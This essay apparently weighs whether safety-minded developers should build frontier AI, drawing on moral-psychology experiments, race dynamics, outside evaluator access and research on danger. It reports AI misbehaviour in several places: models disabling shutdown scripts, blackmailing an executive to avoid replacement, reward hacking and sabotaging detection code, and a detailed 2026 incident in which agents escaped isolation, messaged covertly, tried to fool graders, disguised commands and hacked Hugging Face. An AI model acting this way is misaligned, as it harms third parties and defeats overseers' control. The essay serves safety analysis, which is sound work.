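Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that the harm will happen anyway. Falk and colleagues recruited 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn. The participants first watched a video of mice being gassed to death. Then 124 of them, each deciding alone, could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed this way, or take nothing and let it live for about two years. Of these, 46.0% took the money.

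The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person still received €10 for choosing to kill, but one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. In these groups 58.6% took the money, and every mouse died. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have gassed, so the experiment saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.

Refusing could save the mice only if the other seven people also refused. At the observed rate of killing, the chance of that was about 0.2%, so participants who thought refusing would achieve nothing were almost certainly right. This makes the experiment a good test of what happens when "someone else will do it" is true. The less influence people thought they had, the more likely they were to kill, although they generally overestimated their influence.

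Falk and colleagues estimated from participants' choices and beliefs that they found the death of eight mice as bad, on average, as losing €71. On that estimate, the average participant ended up about €65 worse off than if everyone had refused. These figures rely on assumptions about how much participants differed in how strongly they minded the deaths. Regardless of those assumptions, each person's refusal was almost useless, while a refusal by all eight would have saved the mice. The same model implies that about 14% of participants would refuse whatever they expected the others to do.

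An earlier version of the paper, by Falk and Szech (2017), reports a similar experiment in which people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups where one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation. When group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, 72.1% kept it, although the difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance. Once someone had chosen selfishly, almost nobody who chose later gave. When participants played again, selfish choices rose by another 12 to 14 percentage points in the groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

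A clear social norm may make people less likely to use the excuse that someone else will act if they don't. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments on whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the selfish action instead. The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that people did not use the excuse where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but did where no norm existed. The published version says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

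Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* found that people can stop obeying a norm that they still accept. In the paper's experimental markets, each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When any one trader could serve the whole market, and so could easily replace others who held back, 83% tried to make trades that did much harm for tiny gains. In two markets where individual traders had more power to prevent trade, the figures were 16% and 32%. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets. They also traded more when the researchers led them to expect more trading by others.

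Hearing the excuse can itself change what people choose. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed 2,414 people in Germany and offered them choices such as a cheap flight or a more expensive train journey with lower emissions. Some read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, statements of this kind led to more selfish choices, especially for transport and clothing, and made those choices seem less morally wrong to people. A company that often repeats the replacement argument may therefore make its staff more comfortable with building frontier AI, whether or not the argument is sound.

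These experiments cannot show whether building is permissible. Someone who took €10 because the mice would die anyway may have reasoned correctly as a consequentialist, or may have wanted the money and rationalized taking it. But the findings justify some suspicion when the person using the argument stands to gain, as the founders, staff and investors of AI companies do.

### If developers who reason alike chose together

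The mouse experiment suggests another objection. If every developer builds because the others will, together they create the situation each gives as its excuse. Under some decision theories, a developer should therefore consider what would happen if everyone who reasons as it does made the same choice, as well as what its own choice would cause.

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each values racing alone at 4, joint restraint at 3, a joint race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Each developer gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

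Let *p* be the probability that the other developer makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. Holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above two-thirds. Causal decision theorists reject this calculation when the choices are simultaneous and secret, because your choice then has no effect on the other developer's. They can accept similar reasoning if the other developer can see what you do and respond.

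Carlsmith considers this objection in a footnote and does not think it shows that Anthropic should stop. He argues that some current and potential rivals seem set on racing whatever anyone else does. Their choices are not correlated with Anthropic's in the right way, so Anthropic cannot count on them to follow the policy it wishes everyone would adopt.

This reply weakens the objection without removing it, since companies that reason alike can still gain by holding back together. A third developer that builds anyway makes their restraint less valuable. If it lowers the value of joint restraint from 3 to 1.5, *p* has to be above about 0.89 for holding back to be better. If the value falls to 1 or below, holding back is not better, however similarly the companies reason.

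Carlsmith wrote this in November 2025. By the following summer, many people at the leading companies said they would prefer to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, puts the number above 1,300 and lists senior researchers at Meta among them. She adds that in September Pachocki favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. Amodei also called for slower progress that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

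These people sound as if they would slow down if others did, and the objection is about the choices of people like them. The "someone else" who Anthropic says will build superintelligence anyway is most likely OpenAI, whose chief scientist says he wants to slow down too. If the two leading companies both held back, they would gain more than the few weeks that either could gain alone.

Their actions are less encouraging. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, about a week before Pachocki's post, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The Argentine news site Infobae points out that the only step in Amodei's plan that Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Slowing down depended on other companies and governments. A letter from employees does not bind their employers either.

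The statements also don't show what the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek would do. They were roughly four to six months behind the leader, so if they raced regardless, joint restraint by the American companies might gain only about that much time. Carlsmith's reply still applies to any company that would race regardless, but it is no longer a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to race each other.

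### Two people who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, began research on an atomic bomb in 1939. He feared that Germany would build one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, at Los Alamos. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that according to intelligence reports Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and did so by the end of the year.

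Most of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project after he left. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled that some wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb, but they evidently stayed for other reasons.

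Rotblat's departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, which the project tested in July 1945. He also could not use it to persuade his colleagues at the time, because he had agreed not to discuss his real reasons with them.

Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

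In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually force it to do so. He thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and could now detect when people were testing them. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

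Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide on their own to develop such systems, and said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. One researcher is much easier to replace than a company, so his resignation probably delayed Anthropic very little. But Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Glover's spirals can also work in reverse, if one person's refusal makes it easier for others to refuse.

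Two senior colleagues agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

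Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one, so an intelligence report that Germany had abandoned its programme was enough to end his reason for continuing. A general fear of less responsible competitors is much harder to disprove. Even if OpenAI stopped, Anthropic could still cite xAI or DeepSeek as a reason to continue.

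## Does safety research need a developer at the frontier?

If a developer's presence alone does not reduce the risk, the case for building depends on what else the developer contributes. Anthropic's first answer was safety research, and *Core views on AI safety* gives four reasons why that research needs large models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. Examples are Constitutional AI and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. Researchers also need to learn how problems and remedies change as models grow, because the models they worry about most do not exist yet. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

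The company admitted that this creates a trade-off. Research meant to make AI safer could bring dangerous systems sooner, but too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

All four are reasons to work with large models, but none requires the researcher's employer to train one. Anthropic said the research needs an institution that can work with large models and prioritizes safety. A university with good access to someone else's model might fit that description.

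### What the models of 2023 could teach

If safety research needs capable models, slowing down too early gains little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes this argument about the pause that an open letter called for in 2023. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and had no significant ability to deceive, cheat or carry out cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless "gold mine". He believes that having an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

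The bacteria comparison fits poorly with what Anthropic said in 2023. The company then described safety research near the frontier as vital, and it had developed Constitutional AI on the kind of model that Amodei now compares to bacteria. If that research was useful, more time would have allowed more of it. If it was not, the research reason for building in 2023 was a reason to reach the models of 2026 sooner, which also meant reaching the dangerous ones sooner.

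Amodei could reply that researchers learn a few things from weak models quickly and little after that. This is plausible for a behaviour such as deception, which nobody can study in a model incapable of it. But governments could have used extra time to write laws and hire experts, even if researchers had little to learn from the models of 2023.

### Four kinds of access

Researchers who say they need frontier models may want to study how capable models behave, examine their training and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's responses), control the training, or own the company that does it.

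Anyone who can send a model questions and tasks can study its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at prioritising the right instructions but less good at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training. Neither company had trained the models it tested, but each needed the other's cooperation to relax some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

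Finding out why a model behaves as it does can require access to its weights or training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training. They then asked four teams, who did not know this, to investigate the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model through an interface, did not. The experiment was small, but it directly compared the two kinds of access.

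To compare training methods, researchers need someone to train a model differently so they can see what changes. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) describes one such experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert action before acting. In the experiment's tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, although part of the fall may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. Apollo could take part in this research because OpenAI agreed to do the training.

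An owner can also act on the results, because it chooses which safety methods go into its products, how much computing power researchers get and whether to hold a model back. Research on safeguards for products in use benefits most from this control. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, described filters that block dangerous questions and answers according to written rules. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. By May, Anthropic was using a version of them to protect Claude Opus 4.

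### Research without building

Outsiders can test new models through a paid interface as soon as a developer releases them, but they usually see only the models' answers, and the developer can withdraw access. According to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but that access depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

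Interfaces also don't give access to models that a developer has built but not released. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the study covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

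METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.7 times in a report Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), attributes the higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. METR's range of uncertainty, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both figures. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could still have made a case that progress had not sped up at all, apart from one jump.

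Anyone with enough computing power can look inside open-weight models, retrain them and repeat another group's experiment without asking permission. These models trail closed ones by about eight points on Epoch AI's index, but a model eight points behind the leader in September 2026 would still have beaten GPT-5, which held the record a year earlier. If today's models are highly valuable for alignment research, models a few months older should be nearly as valuable.

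The lag matters more for failures that are just appearing. Downloading a model's weights also does not reveal how its developer trained it, and academic researchers may lack the chips to retrain the largest models. Public funding could pay for those chips without anyone starting another frontier developer.

Government institutes can sometimes study models before release. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, and the intermediate reasoning of models that monitor for misuse. The institute's staff sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI retrained models in response to some.

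The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a way of tricking the AI, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI therefore helped improve a frontier product from outside the company.

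These agreements are voluntary, though, and both examples concern misuse and security problems, which experts can often test for in a nearly finished product. A flaw in alignment may come from something the developer did months earlier in training, and experts may need to see the training itself to find it.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators come closest to giving outsiders that view. They are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. When Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026, he wanted them to check the company's safety practices, report incidents and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. Anthropic could remove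 sensitive information from their reports, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

The companies then negotiated the terms. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters, whose report The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

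A week later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

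OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Evaluators differ widely in how much access they get.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | An important limit |
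|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | To publish what staff say, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
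| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, which is less than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

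Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says OpenAI's terms are nothing like employee access. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though such checks were a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the agreements with METR's view that outside researchers would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee.

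Anthropic's arrangements have also drawn criticism. The company says evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). SecureBio does not yet have freedom to publish. There are also doubts about the independence of Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this kind of work, though developers give it free use of their models.

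Even when outside researchers get good access, the public may not see the evidence. For its November study of Anthropic's progress, which was separate from the embedded work, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what had sped up Anthropic's progress would show other developers how to go faster.

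His argument has some merit, because publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the danger. But it also means that a developer at the frontier gains safety-relevant knowledge it feels unable to share, and the research benefits the world less if only a handful of people can use it.

Staff time is another constraint. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the three outside investigators spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Six METR staff at Anthropic can do more, but they still cannot examine everything a large company does.

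Developers set most of these limits to protect their intellectual property, and they could relax them or governments could override them. So a developer cannot cite its own restrictions on outsiders as a reason that research needs it to exist. Anthropic can more fairly cite OpenAI's restrictions, because if Anthropic had never existed, its researchers might now be negotiating for access to OpenAI's models.

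### The case for owning the company

Researchers at a company that owns a frontier model do not have to negotiate for access to it. They can start an experiment without explaining it to a rival, repeat it on the next model and keep working when the results embarrass management, provided that management really wants safety research. They can also put a discovery to use quickly. Anthropic argued in 2023 that research alone was not enough, and that an organisation with the practical knowledge to build the latest safety methods into real systems as fast as possible was also needed. For example, Claude Opus 4 was released with filters of the kind described in *Constitutional Classifiers* four months after that paper appeared, although the filters protect against human misuse and do not make the underlying model any better aligned.

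Working inside a frontier developer may also speed up safety research. Anthropic employees told METR that the company's best unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, around twice what they had reported with an earlier model. METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence. Even if the true figure is far lower, outside researchers who have to use public models have worse tools. That gap could widen if AI systems come to do most alignment research.

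Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gave a personal version of the case in *Career Update* (2025), which explains his move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic that year. He also considered founding a nonprofit and, briefly, a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly for the chance to influence the design of frontier models before deployment. He added that he was better at technical work than at supervising it, and that he could easily leave a company if things went badly.

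Carlini left Google DeepMind because he had found it increasingly hard to get papers approved and thought the company's leaders no longer supported the open security research he wanted to do. He expected to be able to publish at Anthropic because the people he met there thought safety should not be a competitive advantage. So he needed a frontier developer whose leaders wanted the research, and that is a reason to want a careful developer to exist.

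Safety research is a weaker reason to found a frontier developer than to join one. Carlini joined a company that was already training frontier models, and his arrival made little difference to whether it continued. A founder who uses the same argument has to justify the whole company, including its effect on the AI race. Carlini joined for only one year and said he might have to rethink everything if very advanced AI began to look possible within two or three years.

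The best case for ownership is therefore narrower than Anthropic's four reasons. Outsiders can study a model's behaviour and, with the owner's permission, examine its training and help change it. Ownership is most valuable for putting safety methods into products and for running experiments that no other owner would permit. Its value is greatest if the other owners are uncooperative, so this argument, like the replacement argument, depends partly on the character of rivals.

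### Whether to go further before understanding what exists

If safety researchers do need to own frontier models, that would justify building models capable enough to be worth studying, but it would not obviously justify building more capable ones before researchers understand those. If today's models offer almost endless material to study, researchers have plenty to do without a new one. Each new model also takes staff and computing power that could have gone into studying the last.

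Faster progress makes this worse. If Anthropic now advances as far in one year as it used to in two, a six-month study falls as far behind the company's newest model as a one-year study once did.

Anthropic has partly accepted the point. Lotz (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had postponed training. The delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve the next model's security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it uses a new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. This gives people some time to study the model first.

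Fourteen days is short compared with the time outsiders need. Transluce has six weeks for an initial look at one set of tests, and Apollo has four months to assess whether models might work against OpenAI. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's researchers were still unsure how to interpret some of what they had seen. People at Anthropic can also keep developing the next model during the wait, with help from older ones.

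People who favour building more capable models can reply that new failures appear only at higher capability. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading them. Work on a 2023 model would not have produced that behaviour. Researchers who spent ten years studying models at one level of capability might understand them perfectly and still be unprepared for the next level.

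This reply is true, but it applies equally at every level of capability, so it never gives a developer a reason to stop. At some point the new failure could be a system that escapes human control, and then nobody could use the lesson. Anthropic itself warns that the worst scenarios may look harmless until very powerful systems exist, which would make it more dangerous to rely on discovering failures by building the systems that have them.

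A more defensible rule would be to train a more capable model only when researchers can predict, from existing models, how the new one is likely to fail. They could practise by predicting GPT-4's behaviour from GPT-3's. If they cannot explain the unexpected changes from one existing model to the next, training another will mostly add more changes to explain. This work could continue during a halt, because researchers could still study the existing models.

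Researchers can also create some failures early, as Marks and colleagues did when they gave a model a hidden objective. An artificial flaw may be easier to detect than one that develops naturally in a more capable model, so these experiments cannot fully replace work on frontier models. But a developer has little reason to trust a method with the next model if it cannot find a planted flaw.

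## Does evidence of danger require building the systems, and does it change decisions?

Research on dangerous models can be useful even if it solves nothing, because it may persuade people to stop building them. Anthropic set itself this task of persuasion for the pessimistic scenario, where alignment is essentially unsolvable, and it expected that only work with large models could supply the evidence of danger.

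Evidence of danger can justify building only if building reveals dangerous behaviour, the developer publishes it, other people believe it, and they act before somebody builds a system that nobody can control. If each step independently had a 70% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be only 24%. If people who do not build frontier models could supply the same evidence, the need for it would not be a reason to add another frontier developer.

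### Demonstrations and the access they needed

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, most of them outside the frontier companies, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They used a service that OpenAI sells to customers to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the answers contained insecure code without mentioning the security holes. The trained model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared if the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Within months, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

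Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour, also used ordinary customer access. Its researchers gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some models disabled the shutdown script so they could finish. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish report rates of up to 97%, depending on the model and the wording. Some models did it even when told not to interfere. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, found that the models they tested complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths. They thought confusion about conflicting instructions was a more likely explanation than a drive to survive.

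In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. Each of 16 models from several developers handled email at an invented company. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic had built some of these models, but a customer could have run the same test.

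The anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI needed more than that, because only OpenAI could retrain o3. Anthropic's study of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) depended most on ownership. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models and knew to be vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and other misbehaviour appeared at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

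Someone with an open-weight model could have shown that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but not that a leading company's own training tasks could cause this. Anthropic can fairly say that it got the second finding by building frontier models. It can also take credit for publishing results that made Claude look bad. But customers could have obtained the blackmail and shutdown results from any developer's models, and emergent misalignment could be shown without a frontier model.

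### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious evidence so far came from an accident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it applies to public products. Each agent, a copy of a model working on one task, was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet, but agents could install software from a shared internal store.

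The trouble had started in May, according to OpenAI's technical report. An agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to get online through the store. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found these notes and added their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

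On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, heavy use by the agents took the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of this response did not understand that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

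The next day an agent found another way to leave messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both safety research organisations. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

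Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated grader worked. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (July 2026), had described the agents as searching for answers to the test. Within hours, however, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They had read a paper about the test and believed the grader would also check how they got the answer, so hundreds of them worked on fooling or altering it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

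On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents coordinated the work of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

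Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Investigators also found that about 7% of the agents whose records they read had disguised some actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases they found were small trials meant to fool the automated grader, not people.

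Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company linked the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

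OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. When it ran them on the records afterwards, it found they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

### Whether an accident counts in favour of building

Nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to organise or gave them Hugging Face as a target. The attack is therefore not open to a common complaint about laboratory demonstrations, that someone wrote the scenario to produce the bad behaviour.

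But building the systems supplied this evidence by causing the harm. An accident's lesson is a reason to have taken the risk only if it prevents something worse and nobody could have learned it with less harm. OpenAI could have learned much of it that way, because by the end of May its staff had seen agents leaving each other notes and reaching the internet without permission. If the company had investigated then and published its findings, other developers would have had most of the warning before anyone broke into Hugging Face. Fewer people might have listened, though, so a strategy of persuading the world with evidence may work best when the events that supply the evidence do the most damage.

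The incident also does little to justify a careful developer building frontier AI. OpenAI's agents would have attacked Hugging Face whether or not Anthropic existed, and researchers who train no frontier models did much of the work of explaining why. If there were fewer developers, those that remained would still produce evidence like this, so a careful developer adds only the evidence that others would miss or hide.

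How much evidence a careful developer adds depends on how much would otherwise stay hidden. Hugging Face had a reason to report the attack, but an accident that stays inside a developer's network has no outside victim to report it. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track these incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A rule requiring both would produce much of the evidence that a careful developer now volunteers.

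### What people did with the evidence

Developers have used published findings mostly to change how they build. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%, and Anthropic began using the method on Claude. Anthropic published the study months before the July attack, and OpenAI also knew about reward hacking. Yet OpenAI's review found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating.

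The attack influenced decisions more than the papers did. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training. Amodei, who in 2023 saw little sense in a pause, now wants the industry to slow down and gave the attack as one of his two reasons. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. This is the clearest case of evidence changing the stated view of someone who can act on it, although Amodei already thought AI could be catastrophic.

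Legislators have moved more slowly. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that makes large developers report certain safety incidents. These include cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Several of the demonstrations were public by then, but that does not show they influenced the law. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that federal politicians had done little by late September 2026.

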